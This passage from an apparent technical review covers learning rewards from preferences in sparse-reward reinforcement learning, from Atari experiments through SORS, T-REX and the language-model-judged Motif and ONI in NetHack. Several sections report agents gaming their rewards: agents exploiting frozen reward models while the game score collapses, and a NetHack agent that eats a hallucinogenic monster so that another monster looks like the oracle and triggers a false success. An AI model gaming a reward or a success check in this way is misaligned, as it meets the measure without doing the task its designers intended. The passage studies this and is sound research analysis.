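| 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

At q = 0.0001, there is a 90% chance that all of the first 500 labels are ties. The last row is an estimate for Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen report about one reward in half a million steps of random play, so about one in 20,000 clips of 25 steps contains a reward. At that rate, getting ten preferences would take about 100,000 labels. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person labels 750 pairs an hour, so this would take over 130 hours.

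In Pong, better play produces more varied clips, and labels on those clips are more useful for improving play further. This cycle can't start in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent needs informative labels to improve but can't produce clips that yield them until it has improved.

The synthetic labels also reflected a penalty that the program subtracted when a game ended, as in the 2017 experiments. Before the agent has found its first key, most of the preferences it receives will therefore be about avoiding the end of the game, which doesn't help it find the key.

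The agents without demonstrations may also have explored very little. Ibarz and colleagues report that the share of random actions in DQfD fell from 10% to 1% over the first 100,000 steps, the first 0.2% of training. If the agents without demonstrations followed the same schedule, they spent nearly all their time following a reward model that had learned almost nothing. An exploration bonus might have changed the result, but the experiment didn't include one.

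A person could do better than the formula suggests by preferring a clip in which the agent gets closer to the key. However, every agent trained on human labels also had demonstrations. The agents that failed with preferences alone were all trained on synthetic labels, so we don't know how well human labels would have worked without demonstrations in these games.

### What indifferent labels do to the training loss

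Ibarz and colleagues confirm that Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye produced a high proportion of indifferent labels, or ties. They also show that the reward model's average training loss can't fall below ln 2 (about 0.693) times the share of ties, because even a perfect prediction for a tie has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2.

This makes it hard to judge a reward model by its loss. In both games the loss stayed fairly close to the lower bound, which the paper takes as a sign of successful training. But if 90% of the labels were ties, the lower bound would be 0.624, and a model that predicts zero reward everywhere would have a loss of 0.693, only 11% higher. A small gap could therefore mean that the model has learned the reward or almost nothing.

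A large gap between the loss and the lower bound can be misleading too. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the lower bound, yet the agent learned to play well. The score rises continuously with the car's speed, so the program often chose between two nearly identical clips based on a one-point difference. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes.

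Christiano and colleagues pointed out that ties are still useful if they are not too common. Ties help locate a reward once some clips contain one, but they can't help find the first one.

### What demonstrations changed

An agent that copies an expert reaches rewards more often, so more of its clips contain one. If this raises q, the fraction of clips that contain a reward, from 0.0001 to 0.05, the first 500 labels include about 48 preferences instead of 0.1. The demonstrations also show the agent how to reach the reward, which a comparison of two clips doesn't.

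Demonstrations greatly improved results on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. On Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve results significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance.

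Agents trained on demonstrations and about 1,000 preference labels outscored agents that only imitated the expert in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where ordinary preference labels seriously harmed performance. One possible reason is that normalisation magnified small, arbitrary differences in the rewards predicted by a model trained mostly on ties.

Adding automatic labels improved performance on Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. The first 500 pairs contained 1,000 clips of the agent's play. The experimenters paired each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the expert's clip as better, which gave 1,000 extra preferences without any work from a judge.

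These automatic labels rank the expert's clip higher even when neither clip contains a reward and the two are equal under the true reward. The reward model therefore learns to reward behaviour that looks like the expert's, including in the long stretches between rewards. This is useful when the expert plays well. But in Breakout, the expert never sent the ball behind the wall of blocks, which is the best way to score, and automatic labels made the agent worse.

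In the hardest games, the agents depended on the expert throughout training. When the experimenters gradually removed the loss term that favours the expert's actions, scores rose in Enduro, where the demonstrator played relatively poorly, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In another test, they accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agents' own play, which reduced scores to zero in the games where the agents relied most on demonstrations.

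### A comparison of two learning algorithms

Christiano and colleagues trained their 2017 agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method, partly because they expected such methods to work better with a changing reward. Ibarz and colleagues, who mistakenly call the method A3C, compared those agents' scores with the scores of their own DQN agents trained without demonstrations.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
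|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

The biggest contrast is in Enduro. The two zeros presumably come from synthetic labels, because the 2017 agent with human labels learned to pass cars. None of these agents had demonstrations, so demonstrations can't explain the difference. But the two methods also differ in the number of labels, the number of reward networks, the choice of clips and the regularisation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the learning algorithm.

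DQN's store of past moves may have helped. Each time the agent trains on an old move, the current reward model recalculates its reward. If the agent passes a car before the model has learned to reward passing, the agent can still learn from that move later. An ordinary policy-gradient agent uses its experience soon after collecting it and then discards it.

The table provides little evidence about hard exploration because the 2017 experiments included none of the three hard games. Bellemare and colleagues class Enduro as easy to explore, meaning that occasional random actions are enough to find a high-scoring policy. The higher score on Enduro supports the idea that the learner affects performance more than it supports the idea that preferences help with exploration.

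The learner also matters when agents train on the true reward. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared exploration methods using the same, stronger agent for all of them. Across the hard games, simple epsilon-greedy exploration was competitive with exploration bonuses, and on Gravitar it beat them by a wide margin. The paper suggests that some apparent progress in exploration may come from better credit assignment. It also found that a method's score on Montezuma's Revenge didn't predict its scores on other hard games, so results from that game alone may not generalise.

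### Learned and true rewards with the same demonstrations

In a second comparison, both agents have demonstrations. One trains on rewards learned from 6,800 synthetic labels plus automatic labels, and the other trains on the true reward.

| Game | Average of the demonstrations | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
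| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on the learned reward did better than the one trained on the true reward in Private Eye and Pong, and worse in the other seven games. Ibarz and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because the true reward is available at every step, while 6,800 labels cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. They argue that a fair comparison would hide the true reward on 99% of steps, and that the agent trained on it would then perform very poorly. They don't report results for that test.

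The caveat matters if we want to know how much an agent can learn from a small amount of feedback. If we already have the true reward and want to know whether a learned reward would be easier to learn from, the right comparison is the agent that sees the true reward at every step. In most of these games, agents did worse with the learned reward than with the true one.

The high score in Private Eye is weak evidence that preferences help with exploration, because it may come largely from rewarding the agent for resembling the expert. Preferences without automatic labels did worse than imitation in that game. An agent trained only on automatic labels would help to separate the two effects, but the table doesn't include one.

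In Montezuma's Revenge, both agents scored less than a seventh of the demonstrator's average. Salimans and Chen list two other methods from 2018 that used demonstrations: a more sophisticated version of DQfD, which scored 29,384, and an agent that learned from YouTube videos, which scored 41,098. According to *Go-Explore*, the best agents with exploration bonuses averaged about 11,500 by early 2019. A score of 3,000 shows that an agent can learn something from comparisons and demonstrations without seeing the game score, but it was low even at the time.

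Part of the gap arises because a preference label doesn't record how much better one clip was, so the reward model can learn the sizes of rewards only if it happens to see pairs that connect them. In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies underwater and has to surface for air. The labels didn't capture how much more the player gains by collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than by continuing to shoot. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the extra time for shooting outweighed the small penalty at the end of the game.

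### Human attempts to guide exploration

People can recognise progress before the score changes, which might make their preferences most useful in the hard games. Ibarz and colleagues analysed the contractors' labels and found a preference for clips in which the agent appeared to explore in particular directions, so the contractors seem to have tried to help. But this preference created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

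This may be the same problem as with the agent that stayed at the top of a ladder, where the learned reward had come to depend on the agent's location instead of its progress.

The experimenters also gave the reward model the agent's action as an input, which might have helped it distinguish climbing from waiting. They found no improvement, but they don't say whether it affected reward pits in particular.

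Rewarding progress worked well on Enduro in 2017. Approaching a car often leads directly to passing it, so an agent that follows the learned reward soon earns the true reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to leave each rewarding place and make a long sequence of precise moves. This may be why rewarding progress failed there, but a single run with human labels can't establish the cause.

The contractors also punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the game's score does not do, and the resulting agent was passive. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for reaching the key and −1 for dying, and an early attempt succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise ends in death. The average reward for trying is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, while standing still gives zero. Trying becomes worthwhile only when the agent succeeds more than half the time, but it can't reach that success rate without practice.

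In this game, dying can even be useful. Ecoffet and colleagues found that one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. An agent that has learned to avoid every death would not find these shortcuts.

The penalty for dying may have come from the instructions. In 2017, contractors had to treat a clip in which the agent died as definitely bad, and Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their contractors in the same way to judge only the visible outcome. If the rule about deaths also applied, the contractors were following instructions. Someone might also want an agent that avoids dying, in which case the game score is the wrong measure of success.

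Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, and about as well in most other games. In Breakout and Pong, the judge valued hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because it could easily hit the new ball when play restarted.

### Why a few label errors did so much damage

The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels to separate the effect of these mistakes from that of deliberate differences in judgement. Errors at similar rates made little difference in most games but were significantly harmful in Montezuma's Revenge, so the contractors' mistakes probably account for part of the poor result with human labels.

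The earlier calculation suggests a reason. At q = 0.01, 500 labels contain about 10 true preferences and 490 ties. If 5% of the ties are recorded as preferences by mistake, there are about 25 false preferences, and at 10% there are 49, so most of the preferences in the data are false. In a game where half of the pairs produce a true preference, the same error rates create only about 13 to 25 false preferences, compared with about 250 true ones.

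This assumes that mistakes affect ties as often as other labels, which the paper doesn't specify. The reward model's assumption of a 10% error rate doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't identify which of the few preferences are real.

### What happened when the reward model stopped learning

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained another agent on it from scratch. One might expect this to work better than the original run, because the new agent has a fully trained reward model from the first step.

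It didn't work significantly better in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training continued, the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The agents had found ways to earn the learned reward without playing well.

Poor timing is one source of such loopholes. Suppose a key is worth 1, and the reward model spreads this over the five steps before the agent reaches it, at 0.2 per step. The total is right for a clip in which the agent walks up to the key and takes it. But an agent that paces back and forth just short of the key gets 0.2 per step, or 20 every hundred steps, for as long as it keeps pacing. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned and true rewards matched less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they identified badly timed rewards as a weakness that agents can exploit.

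Continued labelling can close such a loophole, and could have stopped the endless rallies in Pong. In the original runs, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. The experimenters found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model.

In the Pong test, the labels came only from early play. The frozen models from 2018 were trained on labels from throughout a successful run, but a new agent can still reach situations the old one didn't. This may be why the worst failures were in the three games that need the most exploration.

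### Learning from ranked demonstrations

If most short clips contain no reward, one can compare whole runs instead. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which starts from a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The aim is to learn what makes one run better than another, then train an agent that outperforms all the demonstrations.

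Twelve ranked runs give 66 pairs. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 6,000 pairs of segments from these runs, each segment 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the segment from the better run as better. That segment also had to start no earlier in its run than the other segment did, which encourages the reward model to give higher rewards as the game progresses. The model trains with the same cross-entropy loss as before, and a PPO agent then learns from its output with no further labels.

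Ranking whole runs avoids ties between segments, because a segment from a better run is preferred even when neither segment contains any reward. Many of these labels are wrong for the segments themselves, but each ranking produces many labels.

The table shows results on eight games. The demonstrations came from PPO agents at different stages of training on the true reward. The first T-REX column uses rankings by true score, and the second uses the majority vote of six online workers who watched videos of the runs.

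| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | Accuracy of people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
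| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games when the demonstrations were ranked by score, and in five when people ranked them, even though many of the people's labels were wrong. These figures are the best of three runs, so they look better than an average would. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

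The most important exception here is Hero, where the agent scored zero even though the demonstrations included a run of 13,235 points and rankings by score gave the reward model plenty of correct information. Brown and colleagues then tried T-REX on Montezuma's Revenge with recordings of novice human players. T-REX scored zero, while the recordings averaged 1,275 points and the best reached 2,600. T-REX also failed to beat the players in Ms. Pac-Man, although it beat them in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

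Replacing ties with preferences was not enough. Brown and colleagues note that Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man all involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives. Like the frozen models of 2018, which failed badly on two of these games, T-REX's reward model is not updated after training begins. T-REX also has no equivalent of DQfD's loss for copying the expert's actions, so its agent has to find its own way to the places shown in the demonstrations.

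The successes are weak evidence about exploration. In Enduro, PPO scored nothing for its first 3,000 updates, so Brown and colleagues took demonstrations only from update 3,100 onwards. By then, PPO, training on the true reward, had already discovered how to pass cars. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the score poorly, and the agent got its high score from a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge, which appeared in none of the demonstrations.

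Brown and colleagues also compare T-REX with the 2018 agents. T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, although the demonstrations for the 2018 agents were on average 38 times better. In Hero, the 2018 agents scored 35,000 and T-REX scored zero. Brown and colleagues say the 2018 agents used 3,400 labels, but Ibarz and colleagues say those scores come from the full schedule of 6,800. The methods also differ in their demonstrations and learning algorithms, so we can't tell from this comparison how much continued labelling helped.

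### Has later work changed the picture?

No Atari study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have overturned these findings, and recent work on learning from preferences mostly tests other kinds of tasks. For example, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses simulated feedback, given while the agent learns, to compare several methods on six tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies, such as making a walker stand or a four-legged robot run.

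*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats exploration as a central problem, but its method explores only a fixed set of recorded behaviour, picking the pairs of recordings whose comparison should reveal most about the best policy. It achieved strong results with as few as ten comparisons on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. This could save much labelling when the recordings already contain good behaviour. An agent learning Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations has no such recordings.

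Montezuma's Revenge is also hard for agents that train on the true reward. Hou and colleagues report that most exploration-bonus methods fail to score on it, and that one established method they reimplemented had scored nothing after 50 million steps.

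## Can comparisons turn a known sparse reward into a dense one?

In the Atari experiments with preferences, the agent trained without seeing the game score. But often we have a reward for the task, such as a signal that a robot has reached its goal, and the only problem is that it arrives too rarely to learn from. Comparisons can then provide rewards before the agent reaches the goal.

If a program ranks attempts by the sparse reward, it can only generalise from attempts that earned some reward. A judge that already knows something about the task can add information, because it can recognise progress before any attempt succeeds.

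### Ranking the agent's own attempts

*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) introduces SORS, an adaptation of T-REX, which learned a reward from ranked demonstrations. SORS instead learns from the agent's own trajectories (a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt) and ranks them by their sparse reward, so it needs neither demonstrations nor human judgments.

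1. A random policy acts for 2,000 steps, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The agent acts with its current policy. The program stores the new trajectories and discards old ones when the store is full.
3. After every 1,000 steps, the program draws pairs of stored trajectories and labels the one with the higher sparse return as better.
4. The reward model trains on these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, for 100 updates of ten pairs each.
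5. The agent trains on the learned reward, and the loop continues from step 2.

The sparse reward affects the agent only through the labels. Since labels take almost no effort to produce, the reward model can train on about a million of them, counting repeats, in a run of a million steps. A person who labels 750 pairs an hour would need over 1,300 hours to label that many.

The labels also cover the agent's latest behaviour, which should close some loopholes. If the agent collects learned reward by pacing back and forth, its trajectory will have a low sparse return and will lose comparisons with trajectories that have higher returns. The next updates then lower the learned reward for pacing. The reward models that Ibarz and colleagues froze in 2018 had no such correction.

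The learned reward is the average of four networks' predictions. To stop these predictions from growing indefinitely, Memarian and colleagues limit the size of each network's final-layer weights, which keeps each prediction between −2 and 2.

Memarian and colleagues considered using the learned reward as a potential, which would have guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same. They decided against it because potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing the agent's initial value estimates, so its effect can fade as the agent learns. Replacing the reward has a more lasting effect, but it requires a different guarantee that the best policy is preserved.

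### When the best policy stays the same

Any reward function ranks trajectories by their return. Memarian and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same best policies if they rank all possible trajectories in the same order and each action in a given state always has the same result. Under that second condition, the best action in a state is the first move of the best trajectory from that state, and which trajectory is best depends only on the ranking, not on the sizes of the returns.

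This leaves room for a dense reward, even in the corridor with 20 junctions. Suppose we ignore discounting and give the agent 0.05 for each correct turn. A wrong turn takes back everything the agent has earned so far, so it costs nothing at junction 1 and 0.95 at junction 20. Every failed attempt then adds up to 0 and every successful one adds up to 1, exactly as with the sparse reward. But the agent now gets feedback at every junction. (This happens to be the sparse reward plus potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises by 0.05 per junction.)

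Comparisons can turn a sparse reward into a dense one if they are between whole attempts instead of short clips, because the labels then restrict only each attempt's total reward. But the labels don't force the reward to be dense, since a reward of 1 on the last turn fits them equally well. SORS therefore relies on the network to generalise in a helpful way.

The condition about predictable results is necessary. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better because its average return is 1.5. If the learned reward turns returns of 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 1 and 1.5, the order is the same, but the gamble's average is now 0.75, so an agent maximizing the learned reward would take the certain return. As in Seaquest, the labels don't record how much better one outcome is than another.

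In practice, the reward model is trained on only a sample of pairs and fits them imperfectly. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the conditions of the proof.

### What SORS can learn before the first success

Until an attempt in the corridor succeeds, every sparse return is zero, so every pair of trajectories is a tie. SORS has no separate label for ties. Its loss function treats the second trajectory as better whenever the first trajectory's return is lower or equal, so the label for a tie depends only on the order in which the program drew the pair.

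Over many draws, each trajectory comes second about half the time, so these arbitrary labels have the same effect on average as indifferent labels. The best fit gives every attempt the same learned return, whether it failed at junction 1 or junction 20. With a limited number of draws, the labels don't balance exactly, and the reward model can fit some of the accidental differences. In both cases, the learned reward gives the agent no information about which way to turn, so it still needs about a million attempts to get through by chance, unless another part of the learning algorithm improves its exploration.

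Even the first success has little effect initially. Suppose the store holds 1,000 attempts, one of them successful. A random pair includes that attempt with probability 2/1,000, so if a round of training uses 1,000 pairs, about two carry information about the goal. The rest are ties with arbitrary labels. The successful attempt may also drop out of the store if the agent doesn't succeed again soon. Drawing successful attempts more often would produce more informative pairs, but it wouldn't help before the first success.

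SORS can therefore make better use of rewards that the agent sometimes finds, which is mainly a matter of credit assignment.

### The robot experiments

Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid. These tasks normally give a hand-designed reward at every step. The researchers instead gave the accumulated reward every 20 steps, or at the end of the episode if that came sooner.

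All the agents learned with SAC (soft actor-critic), an actor-critic method that also encourages the policy to stay random. One set trained on the delayed reward, another on the original reward at every step, and a third on the reward that SORS learned from the delayed one. Each result is an average of five runs.

SORS learned faster than the agent with the delayed reward on all six robots. On every robot except HalfCheetah, it learned about as fast as the agent with the hand-designed reward and reached similar performance. On Swimmer, it learned a better policy than that agent did. In the 2017 experiments, learned rewards also sometimes led to better performance than the true reward on simulated robots. The reason was unclear in both cases.

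These results show that a ranking can recover a useful reward for each step, but they don't test hard exploration. A robot that moves at random still receives a reward every 20 steps, and some random movements get more reward than others, so the reward model gets informative labels from the beginning. The delay also hardly affects the ranking, because an episode's total reward is the same whether it arrives at every step or every 20 steps, apart from a small effect of discounting.

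The comparison also doesn't include a simpler method, such as dividing each delayed reward equally among the 20 steps before it. So we can't tell how much of the gain comes from ranking and how much would come from any method that spreads out the reward.

### Asking a language model which event is better

A judge that can recognise progress can provide useful labels before the agent's first success. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a large language model as the judge and tests this method on NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent can't memorise a route.

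NetHack shows a short text message, such as "The door opens.", on about 10% to 20% of its screens. Motif treats these messages as captions and has a language model compare them two at a time. The language model doesn't see the screen or choose actions.

The experimenters trained ordinary agents on the game score for a billion steps and recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. They repeated this ten times, which gave about ten million observations, and drew 500,000 pairs from these. To label the pairs, they gave the captions to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They prompted it to write out background knowledge about NetHack, analyse the two captions, and then choose one or neither. Identical captions automatically counted as a tie.

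The reward model is a small network that predicts a reward from a message. It trains with the same cross-entropy loss as the Atari reward models, but the loss compares predicted rewards for single moments instead of their sums over clips.

A new agent learns with PPO, using a weighted sum of the learned reward and the game's own reward as its reward. In some experiments, the weight on the game's reward is zero. The reward model doesn't change while the agent trains.

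Many of the messages with the highest learned reward describe exploration, such as opening a door, finding a hidden passage or going down stairs. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the game has to discover that doors lead to new rooms and that new rooms lead to rewards. The language model can learn this from text about the game, so the agent receives a reward as soon as the door opens. Klissarov and colleagues compare such a reward to a value function because it reflects what is likely to happen next.

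### Filtering and counting the messages

A reward for opening doors could easily produce an agent that opens and closes the same door all day. Motif therefore changes the predicted reward before the agent receives it:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)/N(m)^{3} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here r<sub>φ</sub>(m) is the normalised predicted reward for message m, and N(m) is the number of times m has appeared in the current episode. The threshold ε is the median predicted reward, so messages in the lower half give no reward.

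The threshold removes small differences that may only reflect the language model's mistakes. It also removes most penalties. Messages about kicking a kitten or collapsing under a heavy load, for example, rank near the bottom but earn zero instead of a large negative reward, so the agent gets less information about what to avoid. But the threshold also makes the agent less likely to become passive, as one did in Montezuma's Revenge when contractors penalized dying.

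Dividing by N³ leaves almost no reward for repetition. A message that earns 1 the first time earns 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. However often the event repeats, the total reward stays below about 1.20, so the agent gains at most about 20% more than by doing it once. An agent like the one that stayed at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge would soon earn almost nothing more.

The counts were essential. Without them, the agent kept seeking out armour and weapons, which the language model's comparisons favoured. Using such items is a normal strategy in NetHack, but the comparisons didn't account for this experiment's version of the game, which had no action for using them. As a result, the agent got stuck in endless loops.

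### Results in NetHack

The experimenters used four tasks with sparse rewards. In three, the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. In the other, it received 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. The table compares Motif with agents trained on the task reward alone or with an RND exploration bonus.

| Goal | Task reward alone, or with RND | Motif |
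|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | RND had the best final success rate | Learned faster, but finished below RND |
| Level 3 | No successes | Substantial progress, most with both rewards |
| Level 4 | No successes | Substantial progress, most with both rewards |
| Oracle | No meaningful progress | About 30% success with both rewards |

Motif made progress on levels 3 and 4 even with the learned reward alone. An agent that never reaches level 3 can't learn from the reward for reaching it. RND rewards any unfamiliar screen, while the learned reward favours events that tend to lead downwards. Motif's advantage over other exploration bonuses is less clear, because in the paper's appendix some of them also made gains on level 4 when combined with the task reward.

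Klissarov and colleagues also trained agents that received the same reward for every message, with no judgement by a language model. If Motif worked only by encouraging agents to make things happen, these agents should have done about as well. They weren't competitive with Motif, so the language model's preferences seem to matter.

Most surprisingly, agents trained only on Motif's learned reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The score is already a fairly dense reward, so the learned reward did more than fill in missing feedback.

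The agents' behaviour suggests an explanation. An agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon to collect the points and gold on new levels, where it met monsters it was too weak to fight. An agent trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. An agent trained on both rewards used these skills to go deeper and collect more points. When the experimenters increased the weight on the score, the results eventually fell back to the level of the agent trained on the score alone.

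The score also rewards some behaviour that few players would choose, such as killing the pet they start with. Agents trained on the score killed the pet in 99.4% of episodes, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the learned reward, although the second figure varied a lot between runs.

Motif wasn't entirely independent of the score, because its recordings came from agents trained on the score. However, the recordings didn't have to show good play. Performance fell only slightly when the experimenters removed every pair with an episode that scored above 700. It collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400, but this also left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the cause could be either the quality or the quantity of the data.

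### Hallucinating the goal

The 30% success rate on the oracle task is misleading. Klissarov and colleagues watched the trained agent and found that it almost never left the first level, even though the oracle is much deeper.

The agent had found a flaw in how the task detects success. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. While a NetHack character hallucinates, monsters look like other creatures. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it, and if the monster happened to look like the oracle, the task registered a success.

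Agents trained on the task reward alone never discovered this trick. It requires surviving for a long time and killing a particular monster, skills that agents acquired by training on the learned reward. The task reward of 50 then made the trick worth repeating. In the sparse tasks, the task reward had a weight of 10 and the learned reward a weight of 0.1, so one success counted as much as 5,000 new messages with a learned reward of 1 each.

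Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone can produce unwanted behaviour together. The mistake was in the task reward, and it did no harm until an agent was good enough to exploit it. A sparse reward may therefore seem safe only because agents rarely reach the situations in which it is wrong.

In a corrected version of the task, finding the oracle counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Motif could still solve this version with both rewards, though less often. This result is better evidence that the method helps with very sparse rewards. With the learned reward alone, Motif did only slightly better than the other methods.

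With a reworded prompt that asked for essentially the same judgement, the agent on the original task instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. Results on the score task, where many kinds of behaviour earn points, did not differ significantly between the two prompts. It would have been hard to predict from the wording which prompt would lead to the trick.

### How much the judge has to know

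In the corridor, a language model could supply the missing direction only if the captions gave the agent's position and the model could identify the way out. NetHack suits the method unusually well because the game already describes events in words and people have written a great deal about it. Llama 2 could describe the game's rules and goals in detail, but FLAN-T5 XXL, another language model that Klissarov and colleagues tried, described it as a first-person shooter.

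More knowledge in the language model or its prompt led to better agents. On the level-3 task, success rates rose as the language model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. On the score task, Motif worked even with a prompt that gave no hints about good play, but adding a sentence that recommended killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs improved the results significantly.

Users can also change the goal through the prompt. Compared with a prompt without hints, one that favoured gold led the agent to collect 106% more of it, and one that favoured combat led it to kill 150% more monsters. A prompt that favoured going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%, perhaps because the agent must also survive to go deeper.

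Even a knowledgeable judge can be right for the wrong reason. In one example, Llama 2 preferred a message that mentioned "a staircase up" to one about solid stone, reasoning that the staircase might let the player descend, even though it leads up. Llama 2 also tended to prefer longer messages.

Motif doesn't use what happens in the game to revise the language model's judgements. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) compares Motif, on a set of planning tasks, with a method that does check a language model's ideas. In that method, the language model proposes concepts and rules for describing a task, and the agent keeps those that lead to plans that work when it carries them out. These concepts and rules transferred better to new tasks than what agents learned with Motif, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the checking alone.

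### Labelling while the agent learns

Motif needs a varied set of recordings before the agent starts to learn, which is a serious practical problem for exploration. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that collecting such recordings often requires a reward that an agent can already learn from, which is what Motif is supposed to provide.

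Their system, ONI, doesn't need any recordings to start. As the agent plays NetHack, it sends captions of its own experience to a language model on another machine. The reward model trains on the labels as they arrive, and the agent doesn't wait for them. In a run of two billion steps, which takes about 20 hours, a language model with 8 billion parameters labels about 810,000 captions, or roughly 0.04% of the agent's experience.

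Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of feedback. In the simplest, the language model marks each caption as helpful or unhelpful, and the program reuses that mark whenever the caption reappears. In the second, a network learns to predict these marks, so it can also reward captions that the language model hasn't seen. The third compares pairs of captions, as Motif does. Comparisons can distinguish a few gold pieces from a rare treasure, while marking both as "helpful" gives them the same reward.

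Zheng and colleagues report that ONI matches Motif's performance on a range of sparse NetHack tasks. This suggests that Motif's success didn't depend on recordings of trained agents. The language model could usefully label an inexperienced agent's play, whereas SORS can't do this until the sparse returns differ. ONI still needs a caption for each event and can only label events the agent has already caused.

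*LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later dropped comparisons entirely and used a language model's answer about each new state directly as a reward, alongside a separate reward for novelty. The task was DoorKey, a small puzzle involving a locked door. The combination and the novelty reward alone were each run three times, and in each group at least one run got stuck in poor behaviour and failed to find the way to the reward. With so few runs and such large differences between them, it is hard to say how much the language model contributed.

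Other recent work uses models that can evaluate images, so it doesn't need captions. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback* (2025), a vision-language model compares pairs of segments from recorded robot behaviour that has no reward labels, though such models also make mistakes. The method, PLARE, trains the policy directly on these preferences without fitting a reward model. It can pick out the better behaviour in the recordings, but the robot doesn't explore new behaviour because the set of recordings is fixed.

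### Learning from recorded successes and failures

When a fixed set of recordings includes a sparse reward that shows which attempts succeeded, a program can label each success as better than each failure, without a judge. Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* to avoid a problem with value estimates.

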